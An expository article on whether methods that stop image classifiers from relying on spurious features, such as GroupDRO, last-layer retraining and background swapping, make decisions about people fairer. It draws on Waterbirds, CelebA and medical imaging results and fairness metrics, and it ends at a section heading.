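# Whether removing spurious correlations from image classifiers makes decisions about people fairer

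## Spurious correlations, fairness measures and the path from an image to a decision

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "pneumonia". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following a programmer's rules. When the picture is a photograph or medical image of a person, the label can influence a decision about them, such as whether a doctor orders a biopsy or which scan a radiologist opens first.

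Robustness researchers study whether an image classifier relies on features that merely accompany the right answer in its training data, and so fails when they no longer do. Algorithmic fairness researchers study whether a classifier serves some groups of people worse than others. Robustness researchers often present their corrections as good for fairness too. The argument for this is simple and rather persuasive, but it has several steps, and an improvement can be lost at any of them.

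### How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong cue

To train a classifier, a developer collects $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and chooses a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Training then looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

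Standard training is technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Its formula contains no information about which features make a bird a waterbird, so a network can use any feature that lowers the average loss. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly. They use the familiar example of cows photographed in pastures and camels photographed in deserts. A network can classify most of these photographs correctly by checking whether the ground is green or yellow, but it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

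The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of what defines the label. If the trained network uses the grass to make its predictions, the grass is a shortcut. A network can be trained on data that contains a spurious correlation and not use it, so finding the correlation does not show that the network uses a shortcut.

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues tested the effect of a spurious correlation by turning some images grey in a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten object classes. In five classes, 95% of the training images stayed in colour, and in the other five, 95% were grey. A network trained on this mixture labelled 89.0% of colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on grey images reached 93.0% on the same test. The first network did worse, even though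 colour images hold strictly more information, because it had learned to associate colour itself with five of the classes.

Chest X-rays contain such cues even when no one plants them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 images from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images from these two by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) A network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of these images, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

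A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether the uneven pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the score at the two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This pattern is what a shortcut would produce, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there were positive for pneumonia.

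Other cases have accumulated since. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains, which classifiers can use to identify a collapsed lung because they treat it, and scanner identity, which classifiers can use to predict hip fractures. Some shortcuts are hard to detect from scores alone. *Mask of Truth* reports that when parts of medical images were covered, accuracy revealed shortcuts in chest X-rays but not in glaucoma detection.

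Newer and larger models have this problem too. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays that showed none. In every model they tested, the predictions for other diseases also shifted. Part of that shift may have been correct, because the edits often added a second disease. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs (edema), and in 35 to 50% of those edited to show each of the other diseases.

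### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most research on spurious correlations in image classifiers uses the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set them up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and 95% of the training birds of each type appear on the matching background. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. Its label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is sex, which the dataset records as a yes-or-no label called "Male".

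Two labels and two attribute values make four combinations, or cells. The robustness literature calls a cell a "group", which invites confusion with groups of people. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the training counts:

| Dataset | Cell | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
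| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

These counts show why a low average error does not rule out reliance on a spurious correlation. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. In CelebA, sex alone is a poor predictor of blondness, because three quarters of the women are not blond either. But men are rarely blond (2%, against 24% of the women), so a classifier that labelled every man "not blond" would lose less than one point of average accuracy.

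Networks given standard training showed this pattern in the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. They averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds test images but 60.0% in their worst cell. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every cell correctly, so they had fitted the exceptions they saw but often misclassified new ones. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so each image changes the accuracy for that cell by about half a percentage point.

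Both datasets remain in regular use, for instance in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also includes a reversed CelebA-style task, in which hair colour is the misleading cue and the network must recognise gender. The experimenter chooses which variable is the label and which is the nuisance.

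### When a spurious feature concerns people

A bird classifier that relies on a background of trees or a lake is unreliable, but nobody suffers discrimination, because the background has nothing to do with anyone's sex or race.

Hair length, by contrast, is often a proxy for sex. Like race, age and disability, sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts discrimination based on it. In a lending example from Wang and colleagues, a bank hides applicants' gender from its model but may still include an employment history that lists "nurse", from which the model can infer that the applicant is probably a woman. In CelebA, lipstick is a similar proxy for sex. Sagawa and colleagues tested a correction method that normally requires a label for each person's sex, but gave it labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead. Accuracy in the worst cell still reached 78.9%,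 compared with 86.7% with the sex label and 37.8% under standard training.

Finally, the spurious feature can be the protected attribute itself. Even when a person's sex is not an input, a network can infer it from the image and use it in its prediction. This differs from using a proxy when a person is not typical of their group. A classifier that uses hair length treats a long-haired man as it treats most women, whereas one that has correctly inferred his sex treats him as it treats other men. Both cases directly raise the issue of discrimination, and deleting the attribute from the records does not solve the problem in either.

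Whether a spurious feature is related to a personal trait depends on the data. A network that uses a hospital's metal token is also using some information about age, even though the token looks as harmless as a forest background. The patients in the Mount Sinai images were 63 years old on average, and those in the NIH images were 47.

Researchers also disagree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 defined the term causally. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 104 that it seems irrelevant to the task, and in 80 that it is socially or ethically harmful. They note that the correlation between hair and sex in CelebA counts as spurious because it involves a sensitive attribute, though it is unlikely to do anyone much harm.

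In medicine, the link between a disease and a protected attribute can be real. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) notes that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A model that ignores such facts may diagnose less well, but one that relies on them too heavily will miss breast cancer in men. Brown and colleagues therefore reserve the word "shortcut" for an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance. They also distinguish using an attribute from encoding it, which they measure by how well someone can predict the attribute from the network's internal representation. A network may encode a patient's age without using it in the diagnosis.

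### Measures of fairness

Let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's prediction and $A$ the protected attribute, each with values 0 and 1. People who share a value of $A$ form a protected group. Most classifiers first produce a score $R$ and predict 1 when it exceeds a threshold $t$. Hardt, Price and Srebro set out several standard definitions of fairness in these terms in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

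Demographic parity demands equal rates of positive predictions:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1\}$$

A pneumonia classifier satisfies demographic parity if it flags the same share of women as of men, regardless of who is ill. A perfectly accurate hair-colour classifier would violate demographic parity on CelebA, because a larger share of women than men in the dataset are blond.

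Equalized odds takes the true label into account:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\} \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

With $y=1$, the condition requires equal true-positive rates, so the classifier must detect the same share of women with pneumonia as of men with pneumonia. With $y=0$, it requires equal false-positive rates, the shares of healthy people wrongly flagged. Equal opportunity keeps only one of these requirements, normally the one for $y=1$. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, where 1 is the desirable outcome (the borrower repays). In diagnosis, 1 usually means disease, so equal opportunity requires that sick people in both groups have the same chance of detection.

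Calibration by group concerns the score and not the yes-or-no prediction:

$$\Pr\{Y=1 \mid R=r, A=0\} = \Pr\{Y=1 \mid R=r, A=1\} \quad \text{for every score } r$$

If 30% of the women who receive a score of 0.3 have pneumonia, then 30% of the men who receive that score must also have it. In general, a classifier cannot satisfy all these conditions at once.

Worst-group accuracy comes from the robustness literature. It is the accuracy in whichever cell the classifier handles worst:

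$$\min_{y,\,a} \; \Pr\{\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, A=a\}$$

Here $A$ can be any attribute. On Waterbirds it is the background, and the "worst group" may be ducks in a forest.

All five measures are "oblivious", a limitation that Hardt and colleagues acknowledge in their own measure. The measures depend only on the joint distribution of labels, predictions (or scores) and attributes, not on which features the classifier used. Two classifiers can have identical error rates in every group even if only one relies on a shortcut. So a fairness measure cannot show that a shortcut has been removed, and proof of its removal does not show whether the classifier satisfies any of the measures.

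### Why removing shortcuts should help

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Arjovsky (2019), presents the intuitive case for a connection between spurious correlations and unfairness. It starts with a 2015 incident in which users discovered that Google's photo software had tagged pictures of Black people as "Gorilla". Arjovsky attributes this to a spurious correlation between dark skin texture and the presence of a gorilla. The correlation could never cause this error for a white person, so the errors affected only one protected group.

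From there the thesis moves to a definition. A fair classifier is one with low error for every protected group, under all the conditions in which people might use it. Call each combination of group and conditions an environment $e$, and let $R^e(f)$ be the average error of classifier $f$ there. The quantity to keep small is the worst of these:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^{e}(f)$$

Robustness researchers were already trying to minimise the same expression, with hospitals or backgrounds in place of protected groups. Arjovsky also offers an explanation for why some groups get more errors. Many datasets contain few images of some groups, those images contribute little to the average loss, and with little data a large network tends to rely on simple, spurious cues. A method that keeps only the relationships that hold in all environments should discard such cues, which should help the underrepresented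 groups most.

Other papers have drawn the same parallel. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) observes that invariant learning and fairness research both try to equalise some statistic across a variable, called an environment in the first field and a sensitive group in the second. *FAIRM* (2024) defines environments by sensitive attributes. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), worst-group accuracy "can be interpreted as a measure of fairness".

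The argument is good, but the thesis offers it as a direction for research and reports no fairness experiment. It claims only that looking for stable relationships "could help reduce some of these issues". The diagnosis of the Google case is an interpretation of a public incident, not the result of testing the software. Low error for every group is also only one conception of fairness, and it does not address demographic parity or calibration. Finally, somebody has to choose which environments to compare, and a method that compares hospitals may do nothing about a cue that misleads the classifier about older women in all of them.

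The scarce cell in CelebA is blond men, who make up 2% of the men in the training data. A method could therefore double the classifier's accuracy on them and barely change how it treats men as a whole.

### From a feature to an outcome

Suppose a hospital's pneumonia classifier has been relying on the metal token, and engineers debias it. Debiasing here means any change to data, training or outputs that aims either to reduce reliance on a spurious feature or to narrow gaps between groups, which are different aims. When the engineers move the token in test images, the predictions do not change, so reliance on the token has fallen. A test score, probably worst-group accuracy, has also risen.

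The engineers cannot tell from either result whether the classifier still misses more pneumonia in women than in men. To find out, they have to compare error rates between protected groups, including groups they did not have in mind. If the gap has narrowed on this hospital's patients and scanners, it may not have narrowed at a second hospital, where both will differ. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

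In a hospital, the classifier only produces a score. The hospital may automatically refer patients whose scores pass a fixed threshold, or a radiologist may see the score and decide whether to trust it, and may trust it more readily for some patients than for others. The hospital then makes the downstream decision, which might be to give antibiotics, order a second scan or do nothing. The patient's outcome depends on that decision and on whether the treatment comes in time.

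## How classifiers are made less reliant on spurious features, and how benchmarks score them

Engineers have several methods for trying to stop a classifier from using a metal token, a background or a person's sex. Most make the rare cells, which standard training neglects, count for more. The methods differ in how they do this and in how many images people must label with the spurious attribute.

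### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest method multiplies the loss on each training image by a weight. An image from cell $g$, which contains $n_g$ training images, gets a weight proportional to $1/n_g$, so every cell has the same total weight. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land gets about 62 times the weight of each of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

Resampling changes which images the network trains on, but not the loss. The developer can draw images from the small cells more often (upsampling) or discard images from the large cells until all cells are the same size (subsetting). On average, upsampling has the same effect as reweighting.

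These methods all require an attribute label for every training image, but a hospital may not have recorded its patients' race, or may be unwilling to share it. A simpler variant ignores the attribute and balances only the classes, so that the network sees as many blond as non-blond people. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested this variant in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* and found that it can fail during long training runs. On CelebA, where non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, worst-group accuracy with upsampling or reweighting collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits to the blond men, whose pictures it sees far more often than before. They trained for about three times as long as is usual on CelebA, and stopping earlier seems to prevent the collapse.

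Subsetting improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, because it keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the training images from 0.9% to 2.9%. It lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.3 to 1 in that dataset, so discarding landbirds at random to balance the classes leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds that appear on water.

### GroupDRO

Fixed weights depend on the size of each cell and take no account of how well the network is doing there. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, adjusts the weights during training. It replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst cell:

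$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This is the same as preparing for the worst possible mixture of cells, because that mixture consists entirely of the worst cell.

Training only on whichever cell is currently worst would be unstable. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for every cell, with all the weights adding up to 1. At each step it computes the average loss $L_g$ in each cell and updates the weights, using a small constant $\eta$:

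$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total $\sum_g q_g L_g$. A cell whose loss stays high gains weight until the network improves on it.

GroupDRO requires class and attribute labels for every training image, but not for the images the model later classifies. It also fails when the network can memorise its training data. If the loss is close to zero in every cell, the largest loss is too, and changing the weights has almost no effect. With ordinary settings, GroupDRO reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst cell of CelebA, the same as standard training.

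Sagawa and colleagues solved this by keeping the network from fitting the training images perfectly. When they stopped training early, GroupDRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. A strong penalty on large parameter values worked about as well. But with that penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds cell was still 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. The researchers therefore also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each cell's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune, to give small cells extra priority.

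GroupDRO's improvement over standard training depends on which results are compared. With identical settings, including early stopping, GroupDRO led by 79 points in the worst cell of Waterbirds, because early stopping harmed standard training, which scored only 6.7%. GroupDRO led standard training's best result (60.0%) by 26 points.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, investigated whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise birds. Networks given standard training on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against their usual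 backgrounds scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94.6% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The earlier layers had evidently learned what the birds look like, but the last layer was giving too much weight to the background.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses this. The developer trains the network in the standard way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each cell. Only this set needs attribute labels, and the retraining takes little time.

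The rarest cell limits the size of the set, however, since all the others have to match it. The images should also be new to the network, because if it already classifies them correctly, there is hardly any loss left to learn from. DFR can only reweight features that the earlier layers already extract. The Waterbirds networks of Kirichenko and colleagues had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, which probably helped them recognise birds.

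### Upweighting the first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT) does without attribute labels on the training images. The developer trains a first model in the standard way and collects the training images it misclassifies into an error set $E$. A second model then trains on all the images, with extra weight $\lambda$ on that set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

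If the first model relies on the background, most of its errors should be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, checked this on Waterbirds. The error set contained 78.6% of the training images in the worst cell, but those images made up only 24.1% of the set. Some of the rest may come from the second rare cell, which also deserves extra weight. But Waterbirds is known to contain mislabeled images, and these are likely to end up in the error set too.

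Zhu and colleagues' method, PPA, deliberately weakens the first model by deleting from the image features whatever corresponds to the class names, which leaves mostly the background to classify by. The images this model misclassified included 80.4% of the worst cell, and images from that cell made up 44.3% of the errors.

JTT fails if the first model fits nearly every training image, as the networks of Sagawa and colleagues did, because the error set is then almost empty. The developer has to find settings at which the first model still misclassifies the images that go against the spurious correlation, and this usually still requires attribute labels. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, chose among models by their worst-group accuracy on a validation set (images kept aside for such choices), which requires knowing which cell each image belongs to.

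### Changing the images

Another approach is to break the correlation in the images themselves. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, start with 287 Waterbirds images in which someone has marked the squares of a coarse grid that contain the bird. A small network learns from these to separate bird from background in all the other images. An image generator fills the hole that each bird leaves. During training, the program resizes, moves or rotates each bird and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

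The program picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. The backgrounds don't need to be labeled for whether they show water, because the training data contains the close correlation between class and background that the method is meant to correct.

Background swapping depends on good masks, and scores fell sharply when the marked squares left out the edges of the birds. It also only works on a spurious feature that can be cut out. A developer can separate a duck from a lake, but not a face from the sex of the person it belongs to. More generic alterations, such as blending two images or changing the colours, did nothing for the worst cell of Waterbirds. (Some methods work on the network's features and train it to hide the attribute from a second network that tries to predict it.)

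### How large the gains are

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The 2025 results are from Zhu and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the features of CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. The 2026 results are from Roder and Schweighofer, who used a smaller network pretrained on photographs and ran every method with and without the two rare cells in the training data.

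| Method | Waterbirds (2025) | CelebA (2025) | Waterbirds (2026) | Waterbirds without rare cells (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.9 | 28.3 | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| GroupDRO | 90.8 | 88.3 | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 85.6 | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| JTT | 83.6 | 75.6 | – | – |
| PPA | 87.2 | 90.4 | – | – |
| Background swapping | – | – | over 92.7 | 92.2 |

When the rare cells are present, every method improves considerably on standard training. On CelebA, GroupDRO raises accuracy on blond men by 60 points but lowers average accuracy from 94.7% to 91.2%. Blond men make up about 1% of the images, so for each additional blond man it labels correctly, GroupDRO makes roughly seven additional errors on other people.

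Without the rare cells, GroupDRO and DFR did worse than standard training, because the data contained no exceptions for them to upweight. Background swapping creates its own exceptions, and its score barely fell. Roder and Schweighofer also tested the methods on vehicle images they had generated, with different scenery in the test set. Background swapping scored 87.2% in the worst cell, while standard training, DFR and GroupDRO all scored below 10%. Both datasets suit background swapping, since it was designed for backgrounds.

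Large pretrained models can still rely on spurious features. CLIP scored 31.5% in the worst cell of Waterbirds without further training. Qwen3-VL, which can follow written instructions about images, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

Most of these scores come from Waterbirds and CelebA, so it matters whether a method that does well on one benchmark also does well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods on eight benchmarks and found that it often does not. In the published results the paper started from, DFR ranked best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. Across all methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Even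 scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

The methods' scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. They were therefore not all near the ceiling on either benchmark, where differences in their order would be mostly chance and less worrying. Bell and colleagues concluded that some benchmarks measure something other than resistance to spurious correlations, and they proposed three tests to identify those benchmarks.

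The first test is whether standard training fails in some cells of the benchmark, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. The researchers measured this by the standard deviation, across cells, of the accuracy of a model trained this way. The second test is whether methods score differently on the benchmark, which they measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

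The third test, convergent validity, requires that a benchmark agree with others that measure the same thing. To decide which benchmarks those are, Bell and colleagues needed a number for how much of a task's difficulty is due to the spurious correlation. The strength of the correlation in the data is not enough, because a network may be unable to use it. A network that sees only grey images, for instance, cannot exploit a link between colour and label, however strong. They therefore compared two networks on the worst test cell:

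$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the images and correct labels of the worst cell. The numerator is the probability that a network trained with cell reweighting, $M_{\text{RW}}$, assigns to those labels, and the denominator is the same probability for a network with standard training, $M_{\text{ERM}}$. $K$ is 0 if reweighting makes no difference and large if it helps a lot. A large $K$ means the spurious correlation was probably what made the task hard.

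$K$ behaved as it should in several checks. It rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. Citybirds, their copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ as the original.

Two benchmarks with similar $K$ should rank methods similarly, and their rankings should agree less as the difference in $K$ grows. The last column of the table shows how strongly each benchmark follows this pattern, and higher values are better.

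| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across cells, standard training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers depend on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, fails all three tests. Standard training does about equally well in all its cells, so high worst-group accuracy on it means little. Waterbirds and CelebA pass, though the tests have no fixed pass mark, and Waterbirds' convergent validity is probably due in part to Citybirds, which shows the same birds.

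CelebA passes and has the highest $K$, but Bell and colleagues say nobody should use it for benchmarking. Outside annotators assigned each person in it one of two genders, and the researchers argue that linking hair colour to these labels reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

For a developer with a new dataset, they suggest computing its $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their trial, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. But it never beat the method with the best average by more than about two points, and on MetaShift it selected a method that scored 72.3%, while the one with the best average scored 75.9%. Because this support is weak, it seems safer to rely on their other finding, that reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO had high scores that varied little between benchmarks.

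The result for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, is the most directly relevant to fairness. Earlier studies found that image classifiers do worse on pictures from non-Western regions. Dollar Street has a low $K$, so spurious correlations are probably not the main reason for this gap, and methods that target them may do little to close it.

### When data are scarce

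CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men, but a hospital may have only a handful of patients in its rarest cell. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well correction methods work with so few examples. They used two medical image collections, two tasks built from CelebA and an artificial dataset of coloured squares. Except in one of the medical collections, which was too small to resample, they limited each dataset to 800 training and 200 validation images. The rarest cell had 8 training and 2 validation images.

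A network was trained in the standard way on each dataset and then corrected with five methods. Two were DFR and GroupDRO. A third, P-ClArC, finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. In the fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a generator alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label.

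The table gives average accuracy over the four cells, then worst-group accuracy. In the CelebA task, 98% of the blond people were women. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, and the spurious feature is the colour tint, which differs between two hospitals. In Follicles, the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the spurious feature is their size.

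| Method | CelebA hair colour | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.2 / 40.6 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 76.9 / 41.8 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| GroupDRO | 77.2 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 77.1 / 55.8 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 / 66.1 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| CFKD | 87.2 / 67.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

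CFKD performed best overall, with the highest average in six of nine experiments (most datasets were used in two versions) and the second highest in two. In the ninth, on the version of Camelyon17 in the table, it lowered the worst cell's score, and the researchers could not find out why. GroupDRO and P-ClArC raised the average in all nine, usually by less than CFKD did. On CelebA, the gains of GroupDRO and DFR in the worst cell shrank from dozens of points on the full dataset to between one and three.

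DFR failed there because it had 32 images for retraining, eight per cell, and the network already classified all of them correctly. It did well on Follicles, where it had 93 images per cell.

The comparison was not entirely even. Bender co-invented CFKD, and its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that the other methods did not have. DFR had to reuse training images, which its inventors advise against. The failure of GroupDRO and DFR with eight examples is more convincing than the exact ranking.

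Two practical problems affected nearly every method. The first was that some cells had only two validation images, so their accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and choosing the best settings was partly luck. The second was obtaining attribute labels. Delzer and Bender tried to do this automatically by grouping images according to which parts of them the network had used. This worked for background brightness but not for sex. On the CelebA hair-colour task, the groups often reflected background colour instead.

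### What a high worst-group accuracy establishes

Suppose that a classifier reaches a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA, as GroupDRO did in 2019 and again in 2025. Because the attribute here is a protected one, this limits how far the classifier can depart from equalized odds. Accuracy among blond people is the true-positive rate. If worst-group accuracy is $w$, the true-positive rates (TPR) of men and women both lie between $w$ and 1, so

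$$\left| \text{TPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women}} \right| \le 1 - w$$

The same limit applies to false-positive rates. At 88.3%, neither gap can exceed 11.7 percentage points.

The gap could be anywhere below that limit, and it can widen while the score improves. If the true-positive rate rises from 60% to 70% for men and from 60% to 95% for women, worst-group accuracy may rise by ten points while a 25-point gap opens. The test set contains so few blond men that a result of 88.3% has a margin of error of nearly five points, so one method's small lead over another may be chance.

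The score can also improve without the classifier relying less on sex. Blond men are hard to classify partly because blond people of either sex are uncommon in the data. A classifier that predicts "blond" more readily for everyone will classify more blond men correctly, even if it uses sex as much as before. Balancing the blond and non-blond classes can raise the score this way, even though the share of men among blond people stays the same.

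Worst-group accuracy also covers only predefined cells. The four cells of CelebA are not divided by age or skin tone, so accuracy could fall for older women while it rises in every cell. The measure does not cover calibration by group, and test images from the same collection as the training images cannot show the effect of a distribution shift.

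## Whether better benchmark scores mean smaller gaps between protected groups

A correction can raise worst-group accuracy and still widen some gaps between men and women, as a hypothetical example about blond hair shows.

### An example with blond hair

Suppose that a classifier labels people as blond or not blond, and that engineers debias it because it relies on sex. Its accuracy in the four cells changes as follows:

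| Cell | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 90% | 94% |
| Blond men | 50% | 80% |
| Other women | 90% | 82% |
| Other men | 99% | 96% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, which would be a good result on a benchmark. The gap between women's and men's true-positive rates narrows from 40 points to 14. But the classifier now labels people blond more readily, including people who aren't blond. The false-positive rate rises from 10% to 18% for women and from 1% to 4% for men, so the gap in false-positive rates widens from 9 points to 14.

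Demographic parity also depends on how many people are blond. If 25% of the women and 2% of the men are, roughly as in CelebA, the shares of women and men that the debiased classifier labels blond are

$$0.25 \times 0.94 + 0.75 \times 0.18 = 0.370 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.04 = 0.055$$

The difference is 31.5 points. Before the correction the shares were 30.0% and 2.0%, a difference of 28.0 points.

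In a group of 1,000 men, 20 of whom are blond, the corrected classifier recognises 16 of the blond men, up from 10. It also wrongly labels 39 men blond, up from about 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the label is used. The change helps blond men if a photo library uses the label to tag pictures, but if the police use it to look for a blond suspect, they might stop about four times as many men by mistake.

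The correction lowers the classifier's overall accuracy from 90.0% to 85.0% for women and from 98.0% to 95.7% for men, even though it improves accuracy for blond people of both sexes.

On the real CelebA task, GroupDRO also makes fewer errors on blond men but more on other people. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% with standard training to 88.5% with GroupDRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.1%. These figures don't show whether the extra errors fell mainly on women or on men, or whether the false-positive gap grew. Nam and colleagues warn against taking worst-group results as a "measure of justice", partly because a decision can be fair to groups and still unfair to an individual.

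### Thirteen methods on seven datasets

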